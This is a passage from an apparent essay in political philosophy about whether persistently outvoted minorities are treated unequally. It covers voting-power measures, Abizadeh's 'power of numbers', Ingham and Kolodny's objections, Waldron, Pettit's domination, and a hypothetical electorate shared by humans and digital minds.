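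Christiano answered that the existence of a persistent minority is itself a violation of public equality, so he had not brought in a separate test of good results. His requirement also leaves most questions open. A town could satisfy it with high taxes or low ones, and could still make seriously unjust decisions without losing its authority. This is a good answer if he requires that each group have influence, because a procedure that gives one group none is arguably defective as a procedure. It works less well for the book's wording, which concerns how far a group's interests are satisfied.

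Ten also asked why the standard should protect only persistent minorities. Migrants who are desperate to enter or stay in a country may suffer very unjust treatment. Criminals may serve excessive sentences because voters believe myths about the benefits of long imprisonment. Either group could be much worse off than the thirty, who have lost some votes on roads and shops.

Christiano's reply holds that a major injustice undercuts a democracy's authority only if it amounts to public inequality. He does not discuss migrants or prisoners, but this general answer would apply to them. It keeps the theory consistent, but it also implies that a cruel punishment might leave the assembly's authority intact while a long series of defeats over minor matters would weaken it. Someone who thinks authority should depend on how badly people suffer will object that the cruel punishment should weaken it more.

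Ten's most difficult objection is that the thirty lose because of how opinions happen to cluster in their town, which may be an accident and need not reflect any policy of treating them as inferiors. Each of the thirty has the same vote and freedoms as each of the seventy, so Ten doubted that public equality had been violated at all.

Christiano replied that the division, whatever its cause, damages the interests that make equal votes important. He could add that everyone in the town can see the results. But people can see that a group keeps losing without seeing that anyone has treated it unequally, so the reply does not fully show unequal treatment. It would if the seventy had more power as well as more victories, as Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*.

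Su also questions the step from having a say to getting one's way. Suppose a majority listens carefully to the minority, takes care to explain why it disagrees, and then outvotes it. The minority can still protest, argue and go to court to fight bias, and the majority has shown respect by answering. A minimum outcome standard would require the majority to give up some decisions it thinks are right, although its members have just as much interest in shaping the community. Su would instead require majorities to justify their decisions publicly to those who lose. That would remedy the thirty's isolation in debate, but even if the seventy gave excellent reasons every time, the thirty would still live in a town that other people had designed.

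### Would humans and digital minds have equal stakes?

Christiano's claim that people suffer when they lack an equal say rests partly on facts about human nature that he considered very deep. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought political philosophers need not worry much about imaginary worlds in which those facts do not hold. A country that humans shared with digital minds might be such a world, so each premise of his argument needs to be checked again for that case.

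Humans and digital minds could well share a common world. Digital minds would need land, electricity and courts to enforce their contracts, and humans might live on a basic income paid for by digital workers. But their stakes in particular laws could be very different. A law on air pollution might determine whether a child develops asthma but make no difference to a program. A law letting owners delete idle software might save a human some storage costs but end a digital mind's life.

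Such differences might balance out over many laws, or they might not. A digital mind that could move to a computer abroad within minutes could easily escape a bad government, while a human family would have to sell its house and learn a new language, so humans would have more at stake. But a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would experience a government's five-year term as 5,000 years, which could give it more at stake than humans. If stakes were very unequal in either direction, Christiano's argument would no longer support an equal say for everyone.

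Christiano suggests that groups should negotiate on fair terms, as states do, when their interests affect one another but are not connected closely enough to form a common world. Humans and digital minds might then govern themselves separately and bargain over what they share, such as the power grid. Humans would not be a persistent minority under that arrangement, because they and digital minds would not vote in the same electorate.

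The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubted that a claim to a vote should require such close connections. He asked why it isn't enough that other people's conduct deeply shapes someone's prospects. Under this looser test, digital minds and humans would each qualify much more easily for a vote in the other's affairs.

Humans might also argue, as Holder does for the Saanich, that their common world is older and that newcomers have no right to a say in it. But Holder imagines Saanich people telling settlers that the Saanich did not tie the settlers' interests to Saanich decisions. Humans could hardly say the same to digital minds they had built, copied and put to work.

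Christiano's defence of liberal rights would protect humans however many digital minds there were. As Ten explains, Christiano compares the interests of one person with those of one other person, so small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's freedom. Copying could therefore leave humans with no hope of winning a vote without weakening their right to worship. If closing a church would save a little electricity for each of a billion digital minds, the worshippers' claim would be as strong as it would be against a thousand.

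### At home in a world built for others

The premise about bias probably applies to a digital majority, though less certainly than to people. Minds that never sleep might honestly underestimate how much quiet nights matter. Emulations would remember sleeping and might judge better, at least at first. If digital minds judged without bias, humans would have no bias to correct, but they would still have an interest in being at home and in being recognised as equals.

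Even if the digital majority were fair-minded, humans would find it hard to feel at home because, unlike the thirty in the divided town, they would live at a different speed from the majority. Suppose digital citizens who think a thousand times faster than humans give every bill a month of public comment, measured by their own experience. By the clock, the month would last about 43 minutes. The rule would be the same for everyone and would seem generous to most citizens, but a human who went out to lunch could miss the whole debate.

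Humans' interest in being at home in the world does not give them a right to keep it as they know it. Christiano holds that people have a claim to be at home only in a world of equals, so humans could not object on this ground to losing a society in which digital minds had been their property. Digital minds would have the same interest, and before they gained the vote they would have spent their lives in a world built for humans. Humans could reasonably ask that some of the shared world suit them too, perhaps through a slower parliamentary schedule for bills that affect them.

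Equal votes can publicly show people that they are being treated as equals only if they agree about who should be counted. Caviola and Saad's survey suggested that many citizens might still doubt that digital minds exist years after the first one is created. A citizen who thought they were machines without experiences would see a digital majority as a large number of extra votes for whoever ran the computers, rather than as a majority of her equals.

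Her disbelief would not settle the matter, however. Christiano recalls that Spanish defenders of the conquest of America denied that Native Americans were their equals and called them natural slaves. They were wrong, and their error gave them no claim against the people they had conquered. If digital minds were the moral equals of humans, a sceptic's objection would be just as mistaken, even if she had made an honest error about a difficult scientific question.

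It is also unclear how large a persistent minority must be. In his reply to Ten, Christiano described one as a group "of significant size", without giving a figure. In the country with a million human voters and more than a billion digital minds, humans would be about 0.1 percent of the electorate. If significance depended on a group's share of the votes, humans could, absurdly, lose their complaint by becoming even more heavily outnumbered. It makes more sense to count people, and a million people are plainly a significant group. But then a million copies of one unusual digital mind, which someone could produce in an afternoon, would also have to count as a significant group.

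Even if constant defeat weakened the digital majority's authority over humans, that would not by itself justify human rule. A tiny minority would then govern a thousand times its number, which is the kind of remedy Christiano warned against. His own remedies would give humans partial control over matters that mainly concern them, such as their schools and hospitals, or a strong right to be consulted before the majority decides.

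## Does a voter who always loses have less power than one who wins?

Christiano's claim that persistent minorities are treated unequally would be easier to defend if their members had less power than other voters, as well as fewer victories. Several theorists deny that they have less power, relying on a distinction between power and luck that the political philosopher Brian Barry drew in 1980. A voter succeeds when she gets the outcome she voted for, and her vote is decisive when the outcome would have been different without it. Barry proposed that success equals decisiveness plus luck, where luck is success that did not depend on one's own vote. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) extends this equation to any voting rule.

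In the divided town, each of the seventy succeeds on all 20 questions. But the result is always 70 to 30, so no single vote is ever decisive. If power is the chance of casting a decisive vote, then no individual in the town has any power, the seventy's success is all luck, and the thirty are merely unlucky.

### The chance of a decisive vote

The best-known measure of voting power rests on the same idea. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which Lionel Penrose introduced in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965, is the probability that a person's vote would be decisive if everyone else voted by tossing a coin. With three voters and majority rule, a vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. With five voters, the other four have to split two against two, which happens in 6 of their 16 possible combinations of votes, so the probability is 3/8.

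The measure can reveal inequalities that are hard to see from the number of votes each person has. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) describes a body whose four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three largest members can outvote the rest, so the member with 12 votes has no more power than the member with 6. The member with 2 votes has no power, because those votes can never change the result.

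When everyone has one vote, the measure is the same for everyone, approximately √(2/(πn)) for n voters. That is about 8 percent in a town of 100 voters and about 0.046 percent, or roughly 1 in 2,200, in a country of 3,000,001 voters.

The 8 percent also explains the 54 percent chance of success in Rae's argument for majority rule. If everyone votes at random, a voter always gets her way when her vote is decisive and gets it half the time when it is not. Her chance of success is therefore 8 percent plus half of the remaining 92. Under random voting, more power always means more success, and many scholars came to treat the two as the same. But *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. In the divided town, the seventy succeed every time without ever being decisive.

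Defenders of the Penrose–Banzhaf measure intend it to capture only the power that a voting rule gives people, whatever their opinions. It therefore cannot be used to identify a persistent minority, because the thirty and the seventy vote under the same rule and differ only in how many other people vote as they do.

More realistic assumptions about voting do not produce a difference in power either. Gelman and colleagues point out that if a million people voted at random, the typical margin would be about a tenth of a percentage point, while real elections of that size are usually much less close. None of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century ended in a tie. A single vote is therefore less likely to be decisive than the coin-tossing model implies, for winners and losers alike. In the divided town, the realistic chance of casting a decisive vote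 is zero for all 100 voters.

### Abizadeh's power of numbers

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks decisiveness is the wrong test of a voter's power. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* he imagines two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither shot is decisive, since the other would have killed the victim anyway, but both assassins helped to cause the death. Likewise, when one side wins a vote by 70 to 30, each of the 70 votes helped to cause the result, even though the side would have won without any one of them.

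Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, turned this idea into a numerical score. Suppose three people all vote yes under majority rule. There are three ways to change one yes to a no, each leaving a vote of two to one. Each person is decisive in the two cases where she still votes yes, so her original vote gets an efficacy score of 2/3. For larger majorities, the procedure continues until the winning side has only the votes it needs. When everyone has one vote, a winning vote's score equals the votes needed to win divided by the votes on the winning side. A decisive vote scores 1 and a losing vote scores 0. In the divided town, each winning vote scores 51/70, or about 0.73.

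This measure defines a voter's power as her average score over all possible patterns of votes, weighted by how likely each pattern is. Given how people in the divided town actually vote, each of the seventy has a power of 0.73 and each of the thirty has none. Abizadeh gives Black Americans and French-speaking Canadians as examples of permanent minorities, and he thinks they would have less voting power than others if they had only equal votes.

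This average measures how a person's actual votes fare, which is not quite the same as what she is able to do. One of the thirty could raise her score from zero to 51/71, or about 0.72, by voting with the seventy on every question, against everything she wanted, but it would be odd to say that this made her more powerful.

Abizadeh uses the idea of "the power of numbers" to explain the difference. A person has this power when others are disposed to act with her to bring about what she wants, even if she has no control over them. Under majority rule, a member of a lasting majority has it because, on a wide range of issues, most people would support whatever she supported. In the divided town, most people would oppose whatever one of the thirty supported. Abizadeh concludes that majority rule can violate political equality even when everyone has an equal vote, and he defends federalism partly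 for that reason.

A person's power of numbers depends on how regularly the same people vote together. Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, replies to Abizadeh that every community contains many overlapping identities. He argues that in a country that holds frequent referendums, members of both minorities and majorities will win on some questions and lose on others. If so, persistent minorities would be rarer in such countries than Abizadeh suggests. But Abizadeh could still be right about a town where the same people always lose.

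### The same two options

In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) accept that members of a persistent minority have a complaint but doubt that it concerns their power as individuals. They imagine a place with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters that regularly holds a public vote on white supremacy. For as long as anyone can remember, every white voter has voted yes and every Black voter has voted no, and this is certain to continue.

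A side needs 1,500,001 votes to win. A white voter who votes yes is one of 2,000,001 people on the winning side, so his vote has an efficacy of about 0.75 on Abizadeh's measure. If he voted no, he would lose and his vote would score zero. A Black voter who votes no also scores zero, but if she voted yes, she would be one of 2,000,002 people on the winning side, and her vote would score about 0.75, within one part in a million of his. Both voters have the same two options with practically the same effect, although the white voter likes the effective option and the Black voter hates it.

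The comparison assumes that if one person voted differently, everyone else would vote as before. Abizadeh needs to reject this assumption, because a white voter has the power of numbers only if a majority would side with him even if he voted no. For that to happen, about 500,000 other white voters would have to change their votes with him.

The fact that white voters always agree does not show that if one of them voted differently, the others would too. Two newspapers may always report the same scandals, but if one dropped a story, the other would still print it. White voters might change together if they influenced one another, but the power of numbers is not supposed to depend on influence. Ingham and Kolodny therefore stipulate that everyone votes secretly and at the same time.

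A defender of Abizadeh could still argue that white voters agree because their position in society has shaped their opinions in the same way. Perhaps one of them would have voted no only if society had shaped white people differently, in which case the rest would have voted no too. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking because it goes from an imagined change in the present back to an earlier change that would explain it.

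Ingham and Kolodny doubt that backtracking would help Abizadeh even if it were legitimate. Suppose a white voter often discusses racial justice with a colleague. The smallest change to history that would lead him to vote no might be that one of these conversations persuades him. No other white voter would be persuaded, so he would lose, just as a Black voter does.

### Praying for rain

Their more basic objection is that backtracking gives absurd answers to questions about power. Jones prays for rain on exactly those mornings when his newspaper forecasts it. On a dry morning, someone who reasons by backtracking would say that if Jones had prayed, the paper would have forecast rain, so it would probably have rained. This reasoning implies that Jones has power over the weather. If we instead hold the past fixed, the forecast is still dry and his prayer makes no difference.

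In a second example, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union if the proposal fails, so nobody votes for it. If we reason by backtracking, a worker would have voted for the union only if the boss had never made the threat, in which case everyone else would have voted for it too and it would have passed. It would follow that each worker has the power, together with the others, to bring in the union, a conclusion Ingham and Kolodny call "a cruel joke in the mouth of the boss".

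Gelman and colleagues' definition of voting power also rules out backtracking. They count only the effect of changing one vote while all the other votes stay the same, and exclude anything that the vote might reveal about how other people voted. This shows that Ingham and Kolodny are using a standard notion of voting power, though Abizadeh could reply that he wants to replace the standard notion.

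He might also argue that a measure of someone's place in society should not depend on the accidents of one election, so it must consider how the past could have gone differently. Ingham and Kolodny anticipate this reply. One can calculate a worker's power in a world where the boss makes the threat and in a world where he does not, holding the past fixed in each, and then take the average. If having more people on one's side adds no power in any of these situations, it adds none to the average.

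### A minority voter with more power

The results of the plebiscites are certain. Ingham and Kolodny add a case with some uncertainty, in which a person who usually loses has more power than one who usually wins. Among five voters, voter 1 belongs to a minority and always disagrees with voters 4 and 5. Voters 2 and 3 side with her with probability p, and otherwise side with voters 4 and 5. They might join her, for example, when the campaign has not been about race.

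Suppose that p is 0.2, so voter 1 loses four times out of five, and that she favours the measure on the ballot. Voters 4 and 5 then oppose it. A winning vote scores 1 if three people cast it, 3/4 if four do and 3/5 if all five do. The table shows what voters 1 and 5 could each achieve by voting for or against the measure if the other four votes stay the same.

| Choice | Voters 2 and 3 support the measure (probability 0.2) | Voters 2 and 3 oppose it (probability 0.8) | Expected efficacy |
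|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 votes for | Wins 3–2, scores 1 | Loses 1–4, scores 0 | 0.20 |
| Voter 1 votes against | Wins 3–2, scores 1 | Wins 5–0, scores 3/5 | 0.68 |
| Voter 5 votes for | Wins 4–1, scores 3/4 | Loses 2–3, scores 0 | 0.15 |
| Voter 5 votes against | Loses 2–3, scores 0 | Wins 4–1, scores 3/4 | 0.60 |

Voter 1 does better than voter 5 with either vote. When voters 2 and 3 vote against voters 4 and 5, the split is two against two and voter 1 decides the result. Voter 5 never casts the deciding vote. Voter 1 has this advantage whenever p is greater than 3/23, or about 0.13.

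Abizadeh might object that voter 1 gets her score of 0.68 by voting against what she wants. If everyone votes as they wish, voter 1 scores 0.20 and voter 5 scores 0.60, as he would expect. Ingham and Kolodny can answer that people are able to do things they have no wish to do, just as a homeowner has the power to sell her house even if she never does.

The case is also weaker evidence about persistent minorities than it may seem, because it requires voter 1 to win fairly often. If p were zero and she lost every time, she would score 0 for one vote and 0.60 for the other, while voter 5 would score 0 and 0.75, putting the majority voter slightly ahead. That lead exists only because the electorate is so small, and it almost disappears among the three million voters in the plebiscites. The plebiscites are therefore the better argument against Abizadeh, while the five-voter case shows that having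 numbers on one's side does not always bring power.

Ingham and Kolodny also question whether democracy should aim to equalise power of this kind. Swing voters are more likely to be decisive than loyal partisans, yet few people think this violates anyone's right to an equal vote. In another example, three voters always vote together because of their social background and are equally likely to vote yes or no. Each has an expected efficacy of 2/3 on Abizadeh's measure. If one of them starts to think for himself and votes independently, while the other two still vote together, his expected efficacy falls to 1/3 and theirs rises to 5/6. (Ingham and Kolodny use lower scores for unanimous votes, but the ranking is the same.) Someone who wanted to equalise power would then have some reason to discourage him from forming his own opinions. Ingham and Kolodny also argue that if the power of numbers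 had to be equalised, outnumbered libertarians and Bolsheviks would be entitled to compensation.

### Power without doing anything

In December 2025 Abizadeh published a broader attack on Barry's distinction, *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*. Another political theorist, Keith Dowding, had used the term "systematic luck" for cases where people benefit from their place in society without doing anything. Abizadeh (2025) argues that some of these people have power, and that a person can have power without acting or causing anything.

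One of Abizadeh's examples is an old mafia boss who can no longer leave his bed or punish anyone. His men are so used to working out what he wants and doing it that they cannot imagine any other purpose in life. He gives no orders, but what happens depends on his wishes, so Abizadeh thinks he has power. By contrast, a person whose taps always supply clean water gets what she wants every day but has no power over it, because the taps would still supply water if she came to want kombucha. In Abizadeh's view, a person has power over outcomes if those outcomes would vary with her preferences. He calls this power elicitory when it works without any intentional action by her, and structural when it also comes from her social position.

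In the mafia example, the old man's wishes help to cause what his men do. Abizadeh also describes a small business owner whose wishes cause nothing. The government keeps business taxes low because it fears that small firms will move away. This owner would stay at any tax rate because of family responsibilities, so the government has no need to please him. Abizadeh still thinks he has power. If the economy changed and small firms came to need educated workers, all their owners, including this one, would want higher taxes to pay for schools. The government would then raise taxes to keep the other owners from leaving. Taxes would follow his wishes, although only the other owners' wishes would cause the change.

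The paper contains no voting case, but the same reasoning would apply to one of the seventy who is ill on polling day. The town votes 69 to 30 for what she wanted. If life in the town had led her to want the opposite, it would probably have led the other 69 to want it too, and she would still have got her way. This is not true of someone in the minority of thirty. On this view, the woman who was too ill to vote has more power than a member of the minority who votes.

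The paper never addresses the objection about backtracking, and the example of the business owner depends on backtracking. His preference changes because the economy changed first, which also changed the other owners' preferences. If he alone came to want higher taxes, perhaps because his daughter had started school, taxes would stay low. He has power only if it is legitimate to change the past along with his preference, and Ingham and Kolodny deny that it is.

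Abizadeh's focus on preferences instead of votes helps with the union example. The frightened workers presumably want a union and fail to get one, so they need not have any power under his test. The rain example is harder. Suppose Jones comes to want rain whenever he reads that it is on the way. By backtracking, the weather would then vary with his wishes. Abizadeh could exclude this case by requiring structural power to come from a person's position in society. But a loyal party official may come to want whatever the leaders have already decided. The outcome would match his wishes whatever they decided, even though he has no power over it.

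A narrower definition avoids this difficulty. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, holds that people have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine it. That seems to exclude both the official and the immobile business owner. Abizadeh himself suspects that people should not be resented for power that comes only from sharing other people's preferences. If he is right, such power is morally quite close to what Barry called luck.

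### Two digital majorities

In the country with a million human voters and more than a billion digital minds, the digital minds might ignore what humans want and always vote together against them, or they might find out what most humans want and vote for it. In both cases, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives every voter, human or digital, the same power of about 0.000025, or one chance in 40,000.

If the digital minds ignore humans, nobody's vote is ever decisive. A human who switched to the digital side would contribute as much to its victory as any digital voter does, with an efficacy score of about 0.5. Ingham and Kolodny's reasoning therefore implies that a single digital mind has hardly any more power than a single human. But Abizadeh's reasoning implies that each digital mind has the power of numbers, which no human has.

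Abizadeh's view is somewhat more plausible for majorities of digital copies than for human majorities. If the digital voters are exact copies that run the same program and receive the same information, one copy could presumably vote differently only if the program or the information were different, and then the others would vote differently too. A copy could therefore hardly have the private change of heart that Ingham and Kolodny imagined for a white voter. But the copies' votes would no more influence one another than the two newspapers' stories did, and Ingham and Kolodny could still insist on imagining a change in one copy's vote with everything else held fixed.

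If the digital majority is deferential, humans win every vote although digital minds outnumber them by about a thousand to one. Whether that is power or luck depends on why the digital minds vote as they do. If they just happen to want the same things as humans, a change in what humans wanted would not affect the results, and humans would be in the position of the person with clean tap water. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, give similar examples of people who do well without power: the slave of a benevolent master, and a citizen without a vote who happens to agree with the majority.

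If the digital minds really defer, human wishes determine how they vote. Humans would then resemble the old mafia boss, and Abizadeh would say that they have power. This conclusion does not require backtracking, because we can keep the whole past fixed, imagine that humans change their minds the day before a vote, and predict that the digital minds will change their votes as a result. Ingham and Kolodny's objection does not apply to this kind of influence.

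Basteck and Lojkine's theory shows how a majority that defers differs from one that merely agrees. They measure a person's freedom by her menu, meaning the outcomes she could bring about by expressing different preferences. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter's menu contains both outcomes, and anyone else's contains one. They compare rules under which nobody gains by misstating their preferences. Under a mild assumption about the range of possible preferences, they prove that one such rule always serves a person at least as well as another, whatever she and everyone else want, if and only if it always gives her at least as large a menu. Someone with one outcome on her menu may get what she wants for a while by luck, but if she would get it whatever she wanted, her menu must contain both. Humans as a group therefore have both outcomes on their menu if the digital majority defers to them,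 but only one if it merely agrees with them.

A single human would gain much less. Her wish would decide the outcome only if the other humans were evenly divided. If they formed their wishes at random, the chance of an even split would be about 0.0008, the same as if only humans could vote. A group that always lost to other humans would keep losing, now by a billion votes.

Humans would also have this power because digital minds habitually defer to them, rather than because they can vote, since digital minds could defer just as well to humans who had no votes. If the digital minds stopped deferring, humans could not outvote them, just as the old mafia boss cannot punish his men if they stop obeying.

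### Power held by groups

Ingham and Kolodny find a clear inequality when they compare groups instead of individuals. White supremacy would have failed if all the white voters had voted no, but no change in the Black voters' votes would have altered the result. In the divided town, the seventy could likewise have reversed all 20 decisions by voting the other way, while the thirty could have reversed none. This comparison changes many votes at once but nothing that happened before them, so it involves no backtracking. In a less divided electorate, how much a bloc can decide depends on how everyone else votes.

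One group can have more power than another even when its individual members do not. Ingham and Kolodny can accept this without supposing that a group can cause something none of its members helps to cause, an idea Abizadeh and Vetta reject. Each white vote helps to cause the result, with a score of about 0.75. Ingham and Kolodny hold only that a Black voter could contribute just as much by voting the same way.

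A group may also have power that it cannot easily use. Ingham and Kolodny accept that the workers as a group could have brought in the union, although fear kept each of them from voting for it. Copies of a single digital mind might coordinate much more easily than people do, so a digital majority could use more of its power than a human majority of the same size.

It is harder to say which groups should count. Any 1,500,001 voters could decide the plebiscite. All the Black voters and 500,001 of the white ones would be one such group, so every Black voter belongs to some group that could win. Anyone who complains about group power has to explain why a division by race matters more than other groupings. Ingham and Kolodny suggest, without developing the point, that the distribution of power between groups may matter in its own right in societies with a history of injustice between those groups.

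That suggestion fits the plebiscites well, but it may not help humans outvoted by a digital majority. If humans had owned digital minds and deleted them at will before giving them the vote, that history of injustice would support the digital minds' claim to power as a group.

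## If not unequal power, what is the complaint, and does good treatment answer it?

A persistent minority may have a complaint even if each of its members has as much voting power as anyone else. Ingham and Kolodny, who deny that numbers make an individual more powerful, mention two simpler complaints that the Black voters in their imaginary plebiscites could make: they never get what they vote for, and they live under white supremacy. Other theorists object to living at someone else's discretion, or to being someone's social inferior. Real minorities often suffer all of these at once, so it is hard to tell from a place like Phillips County how much each one matters. A digital majority could separate these complaints by outvoting humans every time while still treating them very well.

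### A fair share of getting one's way

In a 1983 essay, the political theorist Peter Jones considered whether majority rule shares out success fairly. Su adapts an example from it. Most people in a society always put economic efficiency first, while a few would give up some wealth for clean air and unspoilt land. The two aims often conflict, and the environmentalists lose every time. As Su presents him, Jones thinks that if everyone's aims deserve equal weight, each person should have a reasonable hope of seeing hers prevail sometimes. Majority rule gives the environmentalists no more hope of that than a coin biased against them would.

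Defenders of majority rule answer that the environmentalists are merely unlucky. Every vote has the same weight, and letting the smaller side win would make the larger side's votes count for less. Greenaway (2015), in *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, mentions another reply, in the spirit of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, that majority rule satisfies as many preferences as possible. In the divided town, the seventy win all 20 questions, which makes 1,400 satisfied votes out of 2,000. If the thirty won six of the questions, the total would fall to 1,160. That is a real loss, but the count treats every preference as equally strong. Six victories might mean far more to the thirty, who had none, than to the seventy, who would still have 14.

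Su's main objection is that nobody can say how many victories a group is due, which recalls Christiano's doubts about a complete standard for fair outcomes. Victories are also hard to compare. One vote about a bypass may matter more than ten about park benches, and the seventy could easily reach any required number of victories for the thirty by putting ten questions about benches on the ballot and letting the thirty win them.

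Jones's complaint is also less convincing when the losers voted for what they think is right for everyone than when they wanted something for their own lives, such as shops that open on the day they are free. An environmentalist, for example, may vote for a fuel tax because she thinks it is right even for people who hate it. If she loses, she has failed to persuade others, but it would be odd for her to claim that some share of the laws should reflect her opinion whether or not it is correct.

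Greenaway instead describes the loss as one of self-government. An ordinary loser can expect to live someday under laws she voted for, so she has some share in governing herself. Members of what he calls an entrenched minority have no such prospect. He concludes that they have a duty to obey only if the results of voting meet a minimum threshold of equality. This complaint does not depend on counting victories, but the winners may govern themselves less than it implies. In a large country, no voter makes the laws herself. A member of the majority lives under laws she agrees with, but they would probably have passed without her.

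### Harm, and why a lost vote does not prove it

In the plebiscites, the most serious complaint is about white supremacy itself. A single white supremacist law would wrong the Black voters, and they would have the same complaint if a dictator had imposed it. This complaint therefore does not explain what is wrong with repeatedly losing votes about roads and shops.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who opposes letting courts strike down legislation, warns against confusing losing a vote with being wronged. He distinguishes the "decisional" minority, the people who lose the vote, from the "topical" minority, the smaller group whose rights or interests are at stake. The two often differ. For example, many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them. If a legislature restricts abortion, a man who voted for abortion rights is on the losing side, but the restriction does not take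 away any of his own rights.

Waldron thinks someone who calls a defeat tyrannical has to show that the decision violated people's rights and that hers were among them. Her own conviction proves neither, since people can be mistaken about what rights they have and the majority may have judged better. Courts make such mistakes too. Waldron also thinks a majority vote makes even an unjust decision slightly less tyrannical, because nobody was excluded from making it.

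He is more worried when the people who are outvoted also lose their rights, as when white legislators vote for white privilege over the opposition of Black legislators. Suppose the divided town votes by 70 to 30 to close the only school that teaches in the second language. The thirty are outvoted, and their children lose the school. This does not prove tyranny, because the town might have closed the school for lack of pupils, but unlike the vote on the bypass, it gives us good reason to look closely at the decision.

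Waldron assumes a society in which most people take one another's rights seriously and disagree about them in good faith. He accepts that his argument may fail for a minority that faces deep prejudice and has too few interests in common with others to form coalitions. Courts might then need to protect the minority, provided the judges do not share the prejudice. The thirty are similarly isolated but do not face deep prejudice, so they fall somewhere between his two cases.

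Waldron is right that no single defeat proves tyranny, but a long series of defeats is better evidence than one. He says a lost vote is no threat to someone if the winning side has properly taken her interests into account. A majority that did this for the thirty would presumably give them what they wanted now and then on questions where the two groups' interests differed. Twenty defeats out of twenty suggest that the majority isn't doing this, even if each decision looks reasonable by itself.

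### Living at someone else's discretion

In the republican tradition, which began with defenders of the Roman Republic, people can have a complaint even if nobody treats them badly. The philosopher Philip Pettit, its best-known living exponent, argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere at will in her basic choices, even if they never use it. He calls this domination. A slave with an indulgent master may do as she likes every day, but only for as long as the master allows it, so she is still unfree. American colonists made a similar complaint in 1766, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it had full power to make laws binding them. Pettit thinks this declaration was one of the things that particularly enraged them, even though the tax was gone.

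Pettit argues that a reliably good master would not be enough. Good people can become corrupt or have moments of weakness, and their subjects would still depend on their goodwill lasting.

Majorities can dominate people too. Jean-Jacques Rousseau claimed that, under the right conditions, people who lose a vote discover that they were mistaken about what the people as a whole wanted. Pettit sees no reason why the losers should regard the majority's will as their own. His solution, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), is for citizens to share equally in controlling those in power. A summary of the book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes an obstacle that Pettit calls the problem of "sticky" minorities. These are groups, typically religious or ethnic, that the majority constantly outvotes and that therefore have limited influence over the government.

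Pettit explains how someone can be overruled without being dominated. Suppose you spend too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. When he refuses to return it on a Friday night, he interferes with you, but on your terms. A citizen cannot set her own terms for the state, because it governs other people too, but she can share control equally with them. Pettit's test of whether that control is strong enough is that, if the council makes a zoning decision that lowers the value of her house, she should be able to regard it as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

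To pass this test, officials must defend their decisions with reasons that count for everyone, and elections, courts, independent commissions and public protest must force them to do it. A committee that gave such reasons voluntarily would still dominate. Winning votes therefore matters less to Pettit than his concern about sticky minorities might suggest. The thirty could perhaps lose all 20 votes and still escape domination if a court could overturn any decision that ignored their interests. But if the seventy chose the judges and could dismiss them, the thirty would again depend on the majority's discretion.

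Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, argues that these institutions would provide less control than Pettit's theory requires. The theory requires government to move in a direction that every citizen willing to live on equal terms with others is actually disposed to accept. But the institutions only stop government from breaking norms that everyone shares, and a policy can respect all of those norms without being acceptable to anyone.

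Ingham proves that Pettit's model always allows perverse results unless one citizen's attitudes dictate policy. In one example, a government has to choose between a redistributive policy, a meritocratic one and a third that is efficient but denies people fair opportunities. It likes the third best, then redistribution, then meritocracy. Its two citizens both believe in fair opportunities, which rules out the third policy, so it redistributes. One citizen is unhappy because she also believes in meritocracy. She then changes her principles and decides that only redistribution is acceptable. In doing so she gives up the norm of fair opportunities, and the only norm the two citizens still share is efficiency, which all three policies satisfy. Her new support for redistribution therefore leads the government to abandon it for the third policy, which it is now free to choose.

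The problem would be worse with a digital majority. Humans disagree about a great deal, but they all have bodies and childhoods. Among a billion minds of different designs, almost any norm might have a few dissenters, and a norm that even one citizen rejects no longer constrains the government. Pettit could exclude minds that refuse to live on equal terms with others, but that would not help with minds that accept equality but understand it in an unfamiliar way.

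### Being beneath other people

Niko Kolodny thinks domination is the wrong diagnosis. He argues, most fully in *The Pecking Order* (2023), that people object to slavery, caste and despotism because these put some people beneath others as inferiors. Someone can be inferior to another person because that person has greater power or authority over them, or because others hold that person in higher regard. Pettit notes that, for Kolodny, the state's power does not in itself make anyone inferior, because inferiority is a relation between people. Kolodny thinks an equal vote matters because it helps ensure that no citizen is another's political subordinate.

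This view explains why taking away someone's vote is an insult even if it changes no result. But it gives little support to a group that keeps its votes and loses. Like Ingham, Kolodny denies that one of the thirty has appreciably less power than one of the seventy. If they are right, the thirty are not beneath anyone merely because they lose. They would be if candidates never knocked on their doors, or if clerks served the seventy first, but that could happen even in a town where the thirty often won. Constant defeat may encourage such treatment, since nobody needs the thirty's votes, but the defeat is not itself a case of it.

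A critic could reply that comparing individuals overlooks power between groups. Everyone in the town knows which of its two groups decides things, and a child from the thirty will learn it early. Ingham and Kolodny make a similar suggestion, but they tie it to a history of injustice. Without such a history, it is harder to say why a child should take her group's defeats as a sign of her own rank.

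### Libertarians and Bolsheviks

Libertarians and Bolsheviks have lost nearly every vote in American history, and hardly anyone thinks they are owed compensation. Waldron uses Bolsheviks in the United States as his example of a constantly outvoted group with no claim to special protection. Abizadeh agrees that compensating political eccentrics would be absurd. To exclude them, he defines a persistent minority as a group whose members vote alike because of their position in some other social structure, such as language, race, class or region.

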